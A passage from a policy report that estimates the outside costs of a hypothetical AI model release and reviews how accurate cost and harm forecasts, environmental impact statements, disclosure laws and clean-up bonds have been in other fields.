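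| Climate damage (231,000 tonnes) | $44 million | $14–139 million | B | People worldwide, mostly in future | Energy estimates and EPA prices |
| Air pollution | $30 million | $10–71 million | C | People near power stations | National health projection |
| **Total outside the developer** | **$3.1 billion** | **$0.6–18.4 billion** | | | |
| *Outside the total:* | | | | | |
| Catastrophe ($10 trillion loss) | Added yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | D | Society at large | Expert judgement |
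| Transfer from displaced workers | $590 million | $0–2.4 billion | C | Workers; employers and customers gain | Past layoffs |
| Transfer from illustrators | $60 million | $20–120 million | D | Illustrators; their clients gain | Assumed loss of commissions |
| Water | 95 million litres | Up to 16 billion litres | C | Communities near data centres and suppliers | Google's and Mistral's rates |
| Training, already spent | $500 million | $450–550 million | A | Developer | Accounts |
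| Unlisted hazards | Not estimated | Unknown | None | Unknown | None |

The range for checking assumes that each of three inputs could be half or twice its central value: the share of answers people pass on, the share that recipients check, and the time per check. The low end of the total's range is the sum of all the low figures, and the high end is the sum of all the high ones. The true total is unlikely to be at either end, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. If three rivals released similar models, the misuse line would list $10 million for this release and $630 million for all four.

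Checking is the only grade D line in the total, and it makes up 59% of the best estimate. It also accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the low and high totals. Without it, the best estimate would be $1.2 billion and the range $0.4–3.8 billion. Even a perfect estimate of misuse would narrow the total's range by less than 5%.

Readers should therefore be wary of quoting $3.1 billion as the cost of the release, since most of it rests on a guess about how people check what they read. Dropping the line would be worse, because that would treat its cost as zero. As with misuse, the next step is to ask whether the uncertainty could change the decision.

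The time people spend checking probably can't change the choice between immediate and staged release. Over eighteen months, both plans include a year of public access, so they involve about the same amount of checking. The staged plan still prevents $200 million of misuse, more than the $150 million that waiting might cost customers.

The checking line matters much more if the board is deciding whether to release the model at all. Suppose a year of access is worth $7 billion to customers before subtracting what they pay for it. Setting aside catastrophe and who bears the costs, the release is worthwhile only if checking costs less than about $2.8 billion. That figure is well within the estimated range for checking, so the developer should run a trial to measure how often people check the model's answers and how long each check takes before spending more to refine its estimate of climate damage.

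## How accurate advance cost forecasts have been

Most of the figures in the statement for the hypothetical release are forecasts, so a board needs to know roughly how far to trust them. Planners, regulators and engineers have for decades published forecasts before big decisions, and researchers have compared some of them with what happened.

### Environmental damage

Companies that want to build a mine or a port often have to predict its environmental effects in an impact statement before they get permission. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) reports the first national audit of such predictions, which excluded the many statements too vague to test against measurements. The average accuracy of the remaining predictions was 44%. It was 33% where the damage turned out worse than predicted, and 53% where it was as predicted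 or milder. Part of that gap exists because the second group includes every prediction that was exactly right.

Buckley's audit covered 181 impact statements, and some predictions were wrong by a factor of more than 100, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000). Buckley scored how close each predicted number came to the outcome, and the average was 44%. If a prediction of 50 scores 50% when the outcome is 100, that average means errors of about a factor of two were normal. The article also calls the results worse than flipping a coin, but this is a misreading, because a coin's 50% is how often it gets a yes-or-no question right.

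The results of a British audit look more favorable. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and found 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. The other 377 were untestable because data were missing or the wording was too vague. The accurate or nearly accurate predictions therefore made up 79% of those tested, but only 44% of the total. Forecasters can raise the first percentage by wording risky predictions vaguely, so audits should always report both.

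### The cost of regulations

US regulators have to estimate what a major new rule will cost before they adopt it. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such forecasts with later studies of 28 environmental and workplace-safety rules, including a few from outside the US federal government. The total cost was lower than forecast for 14 rules and higher for only three.

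When a rule cost less in total than forecast, it had often also achieved less. Suppose a regulator expects factories to remove 1,000 tonnes of pollution at $1,000 a tonne, for a total of $1 million. If half the factories ignore the rule, the total falls to $500,000 and only half the pollution is removed, even though the forecast cost per tonne was exactly right. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), the longer working version of the study, describes a similar outcome for a 1976 US standard for coke ovens. For rules from the two main federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, forecasts of cost per unit were too high about as often as too low.

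Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs when a rule used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. They had mostly assumed that companies would use existing technology, but companies found cheaper options. For example, forecasters expected scrubbers to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke, but typical scrubbers removed about 95%. The sample may exaggerate this pattern, since it contains only rules that somebody chose to study afterwards, and economists like studying incentives.

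Forecasts of benefits have a mixed record too. *Presume Much*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, describes reviews by the research group Resources for the Future. Of 22 benefit estimates, ten were at least 25% too high, six were about right and six were too low. If a release disclosure weighs customers' benefits against outsiders' losses, the estimates of both need to be checked.

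### Railways, roads and bridges

Builders tend to underestimate costs. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects, adjusted for inflation, with their budgets at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the budget in 86% of the projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

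Promoters object that an early budget is bound to be rough, and that designs change for good reasons such as safety. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that decision-makers relied on the early budget. A release disclosure should likewise be scored on the figure the board had when it decided, even if the developer published a better one three months later.

### Reactor accidents

Forecasts of very rare events are much harder to score. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first attempt to calculate the overall risk of a reactor accident from the chances that individual components would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear power programme, had given sixty scientists $3 million for the work, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The scientists concluded that the risk was very low.

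Critics attacked the Reactor Safety Study's risk comparisons, incomplete data, calculations and limited peer review, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. Government staff had agreed in the NRC's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the risk was very low, but they thought some calculations of an accident's consequences were too optimistic. After an outside group reviewed the work, the NRC partly rejected the study in January 1979 but continued to support wider use of the method (NRC, 1979).

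Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One accident does not settle whether a forecast was too low. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a critic puts it at 1 in 1,000. After 500 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown is about 5% if the forecaster is right and 39% if the critic is. A meltdown therefore favours the critic by about eight to one, but it could still be bad luck. The reviewers had found faults in the data and arithmetic before the accident. A board that wants to test the catastrophe estimate in a release disclosure will also have to check the data and arithmetic behind it, without waiting for a catastrophe.

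### Honest error, optimism and strategy

Forecasts can be wrong because the future is uncertain, because forecasters are too optimistic, or because they want a particular decision. More data help with uncertainty, and comparison with past projects helps with optimism, but forecasters who distort the numbers to get the decision they want will stop only if doing so harms their own interests.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of an optimistic forecast by his own team, which was writing a school curriculum. The team's members, who had no reason to lie, guessed that they would need another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, already knew that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, but recalled this only after the team had guessed. The team carried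 on anyway and finished eight years later.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that deliberate understatement to get projects approved best explains why transport cost forecasts have been too low, though they don't claim final proof. They argue against honest error because it should produce overestimates too, and against optimism because professionals should have learned from 70 years of overruns. Their most direct evidence comes from interviews by another researcher, Martin Wachs, in which US transit planners admitted they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

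The statistical part of this argument is weaker than the interviews. Suppose ten projects will each cost $100 million, and honest estimates are spread evenly from $80 million to $120 million. If the government builds the five that look cheapest, all five will overrun, even though the estimates were right on average and nobody lied. Harrington and colleagues describe a version of this effect, known as the winner's curse. Experience alone won't remove it, and doesn't reliably cure optimism either. Flyvbjerg's later article cites Kahneman's finding that people still find such errors compelling even when they know about them. It treats optimism and strategic misrepresentation as complementary explanations, and says misrepresentation matters more where political pressure is high.

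It therefore helps to ask who wrote each forecast.

| Forecast | Who prepared it | What a wrong figure could gain them | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport projects | Promoters and their consultants | Approval and funding | Too low |
| Cost of a regulation | The regulator | Fewer complaints, and a rule that survives in court | Total too high, unit cost mixed |
| Environmental damage | Usually consultants to the builder | Permission to build | Large, and largest where damage exceeded the forecast |
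| Reactor accidents | Scientists paid by the Atomic Energy Commission | Public confidence in nuclear power | Partly too optimistic, but hard to score |

Harrington and colleagues were puzzled that new technology so often made regulations cheaper than forecast but hardly ever did the same for public works. Part of their explanation is that a government department and its contractors both want a project to grow and would rather nobody examined its cost, while a regulator faces companies that will protest loudly if its estimate is too low. The direction of the error may therefore depend as much on who can complain about the forecast as on who makes it.

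### What this means for AI forecasts

Much like a railway promoter, an AI developer writes the forecast and gains if the release goes ahead, and the people who would bear the external costs seldom know enough to object to a low figure. Like a regulated company, it also has reason to exaggerate the cost of waiting. In the hypothetical release, both distortions would make immediate access look better than the staged plan. Campaigners against the release would have the opposite incentive, so their estimates need checking too.

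Even forecasters with no stake in a model's release have struggled to predict AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, has found that its expert panels underestimated recent progress. This matters for cost disclosures because almost every item in them depends on what the model can do.

Suppose the hypothetical model is more capable than its developer expected. Attacks succeed 12% of the time instead of 8%, customers give it twice as many agent tasks, and it can take over work in occupations that employ 4 million people instead of 2 million.

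| Line | Original forecast | With the more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | $600 million | $1.15 billion |
| Displaced workers' lost output | $250 million | $500 million |
| Displaced workers' shorter lives | $250 million | $500 million |
| Accidents | $73 million | $146 million |
| Climate damage | $44 million | $80 million |
| Air pollution | $30 million | $54 million |
| **Total** | **$1.2 billion** | **$2.4 billion** |

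The total nearly doubles, not counting the time people spend checking answers, which could rise or fall. A single mistake about capability can make every line wrong in the same direction, which weakens the one-page statement's reason for treating the ends of the total's range as unlikely. The developer should recalculate the whole statement for a weaker and a stronger model, in addition to varying one line at a time.

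A developer has to compare its forecasts of harm with later losses to learn whether they are accurate. System cards are little help because they mostly report test results. An auditor can, however, check a forecast of 3,650 serious accidents in twelve months.

### Starting from the record of similar projects

Forecasters can make the first correction before publication, using reference class forecasting. They collect similar past projects, work out how wrong the forecasts for those projects were, and adjust the new forecast accordingly. They don't need to predict which particular thing will go wrong.

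Edinburgh's tram shows how the adjustment works. In 2004, the promoter of Line 2 estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, used government figures drawn from completed rail projects instead. Flyvbjerg gives the calculation:

- Half of past rail projects had overrun by 40% or less, so a budget with a 50% chance of being enough was £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million.
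- Four-fifths had overrun by 57% or less, so a budget with an 80% chance of being enough was £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

The promoter's own allowance did not reach even the 50% level. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describe what happened to the wider scheme, which had a different scope, so its budget can't be compared directly with Line 2's. Its 2007 business case allowed 15% for risk and claimed 90% certainty that this would be enough. The government's rail figures implied 68% for that level of certainty. The tram eventually overran by 52%, which is worse than the typical rail project but well within the normal range. (Flyvbjerg had helped produce those government figures, so he was judging the tram by his own yardstick.)

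The planners knew about such adjustments but found reasons not to apply them in full. In 2005, they classed the tram as a "standard" engineering project, a category for which their source had data on only three projects, all roads. They then cut the recommended allowance from 44% to 24% because they were making progress in managing 237 identified risks, though nobody could know whether the risk management would work until construction began.

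The weak point of the method is choosing the comparison group. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) explains that a group of very similar cases may be too small to be useful, while a larger group may contain cases that are not much like the one being forecast. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) notes that finding past projects with valid data takes the most time. Both problems are serious for AI because few developers have kept records of their forecasts and each model can do things the last one couldn't.

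A developer can still start by adjusting its forecast for its own past errors. Suppose it forecast accident losses for five earlier models, and the actual losses were 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 4 times the forecast. The median is 1.5, so the $73 million accident forecast becomes about $110 million. Four of the five losses were no more than twice the forecast, so doubling the forecast to $146 million gives a figure with roughly an 80% chance of being high enough. Five cases are far too few for confidence, since Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30. Several developers could reach that number by pooling their records. No such record exists for catastrophes, and Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past.

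### Outside estimators, scores and review dates

The next step is to have an outsider make the estimate. This works best when the outsider answers to the people making the decision, as Ove Arup did, and starts from independent data. Asking an outsider to review the promoter's calculation is weaker. An independent review of the Edinburgh business case endorsed its budget and its 90% certainty, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that experts are optimistic too. Transport Scotland, a government agency, had called an earlier 12% allowance optimistic, but the project team replied that its contracts made this project different. The disclosure should therefore include an outside estimate beside the developer's, with both sets of assumptions, so that the developer can't dismiss it in private.

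Forecasts given as ranges can be scored fairly afterwards. If a developer gives many ranges that it says have an 80% chance of containing the outcome, about eight in ten should contain it. Counting only hits would reward absurdly wide ranges, so a common scoring rule also counts width. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, and lower scores are better. If one forecaster predicts that accidents will cost $24 million to $219 million, another predicts $60 million to $90 million, and the true figure is $100 million, the first scores 195 and the second scores 30 + 100 = 130. The narrower forecast scores better even though it missed. If the true figure is $150 million, the first still scores 195 but the second scores 630.

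Scoring a forecast is pointless if the forecaster can quietly revise it. Each forecast needs a number and a date, such as "no more than 7,300 serious accidents in the first twelve months, with 80% confidence". The developer can give an auditor a copy before the deployment decision. If some inputs are confidential, the developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents. The developer can add later forecasts alongside the original but shouldn't replace it.

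Finally, someone has to check the forecasts against what happened. Ann Joyner, an environmental consultant interviewed by Canadian Consulting Engineer, knew of no follow-up studies of earlier assessments and blamed budgets that left no money for them. Harrington and colleagues note that regulators have no legal duty to check most of their forecasts and might be embarrassed by the results. But monitoring tends to happen when a permit requires it. The disclosure should therefore set the review date, name the reviewer and set aside the money before the release, while the developer still wants something from its readers.

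### Signs of a poor forecast

Some weaknesses are visible before anyone knows the outcome. A reader of an AI cost disclosure should look for these:

- It gives a single figure, or a range without saying how likely the outcome is to fall inside it.
- It has no baseline, so nobody will be able to tell which losses the release caused.
- No outcome could prove it wrong. "Effects are expected to be minor" is an example.
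- Its allowance for error is much smaller than the errors in similar past forecasts, or it doesn't mention any.
- It compares the release with a handful of cases chosen by people who want approval.
- It takes credit for safeguards that nobody has yet tried in real use.
- Everything has to go according to plan. The 1987 share prospectus for the Channel Tunnel called 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, and the tunnel overran by 80%.

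A forecast can look thorough and still allow too little for risk. The Edinburgh business case had a risk register, a computer simulation, a stated level of certainty and an independent review, but its allowance for risk was far too low given the record of past rail projects.

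## Whether advance disclosure has changed decisions in other fields

Even an accurate forecast is useful only if somebody acts on it. Governments have required estimates or reports of harm for more than fifty years, so we have some evidence on how often people act on them. Some laws require a public body to describe a project's effects before approving it. Others require companies to report each year on the harm they have done, or to set money aside before they start work.

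### Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, became the model for similar laws around the world. It applies to projects that a federal agency carries out, funds or approves. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency has to write an environmental impact statement first. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*, describe the usual steps:

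1. The agency announces the project and asks the public which effects it should study.
2. It publishes a draft that describes several alternatives, estimates the effects of each, and justifies the one it prefers.
3. The public typically has 45 days to comment.
4. The agency publishes a final version with its replies to the comments.
5. After a further wait, typically 30 days, it announces its decision, its reasons and any measures it will take to reduce the harm.

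Most federal actions skip detailed environmental review because agencies class them as harmless. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that about 98% of the Department of Energy's reviews were exemptions of this kind. The department's full environmental impact statements took 33 months and cost $5.8 million on average.

The alternatives let decision-makers compare the harms of different options, including doing nothing, which serves as the baseline. The baseline can be worse than people expect. In the 1980s, the US Forest Service studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley. It found that private building would push air quality below state standards even without the resort, mainly because new residents would burn wood for heat.

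Under NEPA, an agency may approve a project even if its environmental impact statement predicts terrible damage. But if the statement leaves out something it should have covered, opponents can sue, and a court can stop the project until the agency fixes the document. Agencies therefore have a stronger reason to write a complete statement than to choose a less harmful project. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, most of them under 15 pages long. Fifty years later, the statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah was more than 3,600 pages long.

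### What the courts enforce

A proposed ski resort led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which settled how little the National Environmental Policy Act restricts an agency's final decision. The state's largest migratory deer herd wintered in the valley. The state's wildlife department warned that the resort and the development around it could cut the herd by more than half and cost local businesses over $3 million a year. The Forest Service expected the herd to shrink by about 15%. It included both estimates in its environmental impact statement, then approved a resort for 8,200 skiers.

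A lower court required a full plan to protect the deer and, if the Forest Service could not get good enough information, a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, because NEPA forbids only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

The court still expected statements to influence decisions, because an agency that has to study a harm is less likely to notice it only after the money is spent. Publishing a statement also alerts other public bodies. In the Methow Valley, only the county and the state could limit wood stoves or building on the deer's winter range, and the statement gave them time to do so.

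The ski area was never built. The Seattle Times' *No Peace In The Valley* (1999) reports that the first developer grew tired of lawsuits and sold the site, while HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State, says the ski plan ended because of money. Both may be right, since years of litigation are expensive. High Country News' *Land trust becomes green developer* reports that a later owner planned a 565-lot resort on the land but could not get the water rights, and that a conservation group bought the land. Construction was therefore finally stopped by water law, which allows applications to be refused.

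Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, counts eighteen Supreme Court cases under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and the environmental side lost every one. The latest, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned a proposed Utah railway that would carry crude oil to the national network. A lower court had thrown out the railway's approval because the 3,600-page environmental review did not adequately cover the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

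All eight participating justices disagreed with the lower court, but they split five to three on the reasons, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) explains. The majority held that the agency had to study only the railway itself, and that judges should defer to agencies about what a statement covers. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the minority of three, reasoned more narrowly that the agency was not responsible for harm from what other companies might do with the oil, because it had no legal power to refuse a railway on that basis.

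The difference would matter for an AI law modeled on NEPA. Most of the outside losses in the hypothetical release depend on the choices of other people, such as criminals who attack hospitals and employers who cut jobs. A law built on the majority's reasoning might let the developer leave many of these losses out of its disclosure. Under Sotomayor's test, the developer would probably have to include them, because it is free to hold back a model for any reason.

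The ruling also reduced the penalty for a poor statement. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court that finds a fault can leave the approval in place while the agency fixes it. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that, shortly before the ruling, the White House council that had written the common rules for all agencies withdrew them. The environmental law group Earthjustice complains that 16 agencies then announced new procedures at the same time and allowed 30 days for comments on several hundred pages of changes. The evidence below comes from before these changes, when agencies had more to fear from a court.

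### Whether projects changed

Agencies often adjust a project after they publish a draft. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental decisions* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 environmental impact statements from a period of 22 years. In 69 of them, the agency changed the alternatives and credited public comments. In 45, it changed its plans to reduce harm, and it credited comments in all 45. Agencies switched to a new preferred alternative much less often. The abstract gives the figure as 21 of 104 cases in one place and 11% in another.

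These figures rely on the agencies' own explanations. An agency that has to show it listened has a reason to credit the public for a change it wanted anyway, so a perfect record of crediting the public is a little suspicious. The changes counted also range in importance from moving an access road to cancelling a dam.

Ulibarri and colleagues found much less change. They used software to sort each sentence of the draft and final statements for 27 water and energy projects in California by subject, such as water, wildlife or climate. If comments mattered, the subjects that worried the public should have taken up more of the final version, but the balance between subjects hardly changed. This test can miss improvements, because a decision to move a pipeline away from a river might change only a few sentences. The result is therefore better evidence that the analysis stayed the same than that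 the projects did.

Ulibarri and colleagues found only one study of whether impact statements influence regulators' decisions. In that study, the statement had little effect, but the working group formed to prepare it did influence the decision. This supports the idea that people learn from making an estimate, but it offers little support for publishing one.

Delay is easier to measure. Bennon and Wilson followed 355 large energy and transport projects whose final environmental impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. By autumn 2022, 47% were operating, 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning, and 14% had been cancelled. Opponents had challenged 28% of the projects in court, usually under NEPA.

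| Type of project | Projects | Average years of review | Share taken to court | In operation | Unfinished | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 | 64% | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 | 38% | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Improved highways | 71 | 7.1 | 20% | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 | 26% | 29% | 65% | 6% |

Bennon and Wilson attribute the pattern partly to who pays. A solar company has its own money at risk, so it finishes its environmental impact statement quickly and accepts the risk of a lawsuit. A highway department spends public money, so it can keep revising the document until little is left to sue over. Solar farms attracted more lawsuits than oil and gas pipelines, so opponents also use the law against projects with environmental benefits.

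This evidence does not show that NEPA caused the cancellations. Solar companies also abandon projects because prices fall or lenders withdraw, and there is no comparable group of large projects that did not undergo review. The sample also includes only projects with completed environmental impact statements, so it misses those that developers dropped during the review or never proposed because of it, which may be the most important effects.

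A failed lawsuit can still change a decision by delaying a project. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, from the Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group, found that agencies won about 80% of challenges. Ten groups brought two-thirds of the cases against forest projects and lost 77% of them, but those cases delayed the projects by 3.7 years on average. If a developer discounts the future at 8% a year, a delay that long cuts the present value of a $100 million payment to about $75 million, which is enough to make some projects no longer worth building.

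Critics see this as a private veto that Congress never meant to give anyone. Defenders can point to research by Adelman and Glicksman, summarised by Bennon and Wilson, which found that environmental groups won their cases more often than other plaintiffs did. That would be odd if the groups sued only to cause delay. But the threat of delay is a poor way to separate good projects from bad ones. In one survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the chance of a lawsuit above the likely environmental damage when they decided whether a project needed a full statement.

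### Experiments on dangerous viruses

The United States has also used a risk assessment to decide whether to pay for gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. These experiments can show which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but a lab accident could also cause one.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about twenty existing projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let roughly half of them resume.

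The NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits while funding was paused. Gryphon's 2016 report, about 1,000 pages long, estimated how much more harm an escaped strain would do if it were more contagious, more deadly or resistant to vaccines. There were too few records of human error in laboratories to reliably estimate the yearly probability of an accident, so the report mostly compared modified strains with natural ones. It described the benefits without quantifying them, so nobody could use it to calculate whether they outweighed the risks.

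The assessment was still useful because it showed that most of the experiments added little risk and a few added a great deal. The government's advisers recommended extra review only for those few. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework in December 2017, and the pause ended. Under the framework, agencies would refer worrying proposals to a panel, which would consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

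Fewer than five projects had gone through the panel by early 2023. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do such work, or the prospect of review discouraged them from proposing it, or funding officials failed to refer projects that qualified. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office gave some support to the last explanation. Officials had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create an enhanced pandemic virus, but the department had never explained what that meant.

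The panel also worked in private. The public learned that the panel had approved two bird flu projects only when *Science* reported it in 2019, so outside scientists could not dispute the assessment before the decision. The framework covered only research that the department funded, and a privately funded laboratory could ignore it.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order calling for its replacement within 120 days and a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, and the deadline passed in September without a new policy. In both 2014 and 2025, experiments stopped because the funder withheld money, before anyone had finished a full assessment. The 2016 assessment had more influence on which experiments could restart.

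### Public reporting of harm

Many more studies examine laws that require companies to report harm regularly. These laws mostly concern past harm, so they bear on advance disclosure only indirectly. A mine owner who publishes last year's injuries can still prevent next year's, but a developer can't take back a model it has released for download. The studies are useful mainly because they show whether managers behave differently when they know others will see the result.

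The oldest example is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size have to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The program penalizes factories for failing to report, but not for reporting high figures.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that listed companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day its first figures were published in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industries. Publicity may have changed their behaviour, but the worst polluters may also have had the cheapest cuts left to make.

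Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, a figure that supporters of disclosure often cite. It is much weaker evidence than it looks because every large factory in the country had to report, leaving no similar group for comparison, and the Clean Air Act became stricter in 1990. Factories can also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with air monitor readings and found that large reported falls did not always appear in the readings.

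Some of the decline in reported releases came from factories that dropped out of the data. A factory that uses slightly less than the threshold amount of a chemical reports nothing, so its releases count as zero in the totals. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. An AI disclosure law that applied only above a certain number of users or amount of computing would create the same problem.

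### Mines and carbon emissions

Studies of two later laws have better designs because each law covered only some companies, which lets researchers compare changes at those companies with changes at the others. For example, if injuries fell from 100 to 78 at mines that have to report and from 100 to 90 at mines that don't, the reporting mines would have 13% fewer injuries than if they had followed the other mines' trend.

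Since 2010, US companies that file with the SEC have had to include their mines' safety violations and deaths in their financial reports. Anyone could already find this information on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the improvement cost the companies money.

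The result is striking because the law revealed almost nothing new. It put existing information in front of investors and the executives who had to sign the report. But the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, which killed 29 miners, could also explain the result. The mine's owner was a listed company, so other listed companies may have become more careful after the explosion, regardless of the law. More inspections can't easily explain the fall in recorded violations, since they would tend to raise the number, but fear of another disaster could. Christensen and colleagues examined such explanations and concluded that wider circulation of the records was responsible.

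The United Kingdom has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared British companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. It used emissions that factories and power stations already had to report to the authorities under the EU's carbon market, so the companies could not produce the result by changing how they counted. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant loss in profit margins.

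Britain also introduced an extra carbon charge on power stations in 2013, so the comparison is more convincing for factories than for electricity companies. The data also wouldn't show whether a company had moved production outside Europe. But two studies of different industries and countries found effects of similar size, so it is fairly likely that reports of this kind reduce harm somewhat.

Neither study found anything like a reversal of a major decision. Mines stayed open and became a little safer. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be better monitoring or fewer accidents after release. These studies can't show whether a published estimate would stop a release.

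### When every company gives the same warning

Risk statements in securities filings describe possible future harms, but they can become less informative as more companies make them. In October 2011, the SEC issued guidance on when companies should warn investors about cyberattacks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Guidance and Disclosed Cybersecurity Risk Factors*, found that companies that gave such warnings before the guidance went on to report more attacks. After the guidance, the mere presence of a warning no longer predicted later reports of attacks.

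For example, suppose that 20 out of 100 companies will suffer an attack next year. If only 30 companies issue a warning, and 12 of those are among the 20, a warning raises a company's estimated risk from 20% to 40%. If all 100 companies issue one, the estimate for each company stays at 20%.

Lawyers encourage companies to use generic warnings, because a company can get into trouble for omitting a warning but rarely for including an unnecessary one. Warnings about AI, which most S&P 500 companies now give, may be becoming generic too. Disclosures would be less likely to become generic if companies had to publish numbers, because if they all gave the same number, some would be visibly wrong.

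### Money set aside in advance

Financial assurance requires a company to set aside money, a bond or insurance in advance to cover the estimated cost of harm it might cause. Before a US coal mine can open, its owner has to submit a plan for restoring the land. The regulator estimates what it would cost to hire someone else to do the work, and the owner provides a bond for that amount. The owner gets the bond back as it restores the land. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the regulator uses the money to pay for the restoration.

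Suppose a mine would earn its owner $50 million before a clean-up costing $60 million, so society would be better off without it. The owner will still open it if they can keep the earnings and let the company go bankrupt. If the owner must first post a $60 million bond, the mine becomes a bad investment, and the owner abandons the plan without a regulator having to refuse it. With a bond of only $20 million, the owner can still make $30 million by forfeiting the bond and leaving the site as it is. The decision therefore depends on an honest estimate of the clean-up cost, and the owner has an incentive to argue for a low one.

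Clean-up bonds have sometimes been much too small. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left behind a river poisoned with acid and metals. The mine's bond was worth less than $10 million, and the clean-up has cost the public more than $150 million.

Many states also let large coal companies "self-bond", or promise to pay for mine cleanup with only their own finances as backing. Three of the biggest (Alpha, Arch and Peabody) went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. The companies largely replaced the promises with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy, so the public avoided most of the loss. But the promises were least reliable when the companies were in financial trouble, which was when the public needed them.

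The best evidence that bonds change decisions comes from oil and gas wells. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how producers responded when Texas tightened its bond requirement in the early 2000s. About 6% of them left the business almost immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records than those that stayed. The remaining smaller producers pumped about 4% less oil, and pollution and abandoned wells declined. The largest fifth of producers, which pump most of the oil, carried on as before, presumably because they had always expected to pay for their own damage.

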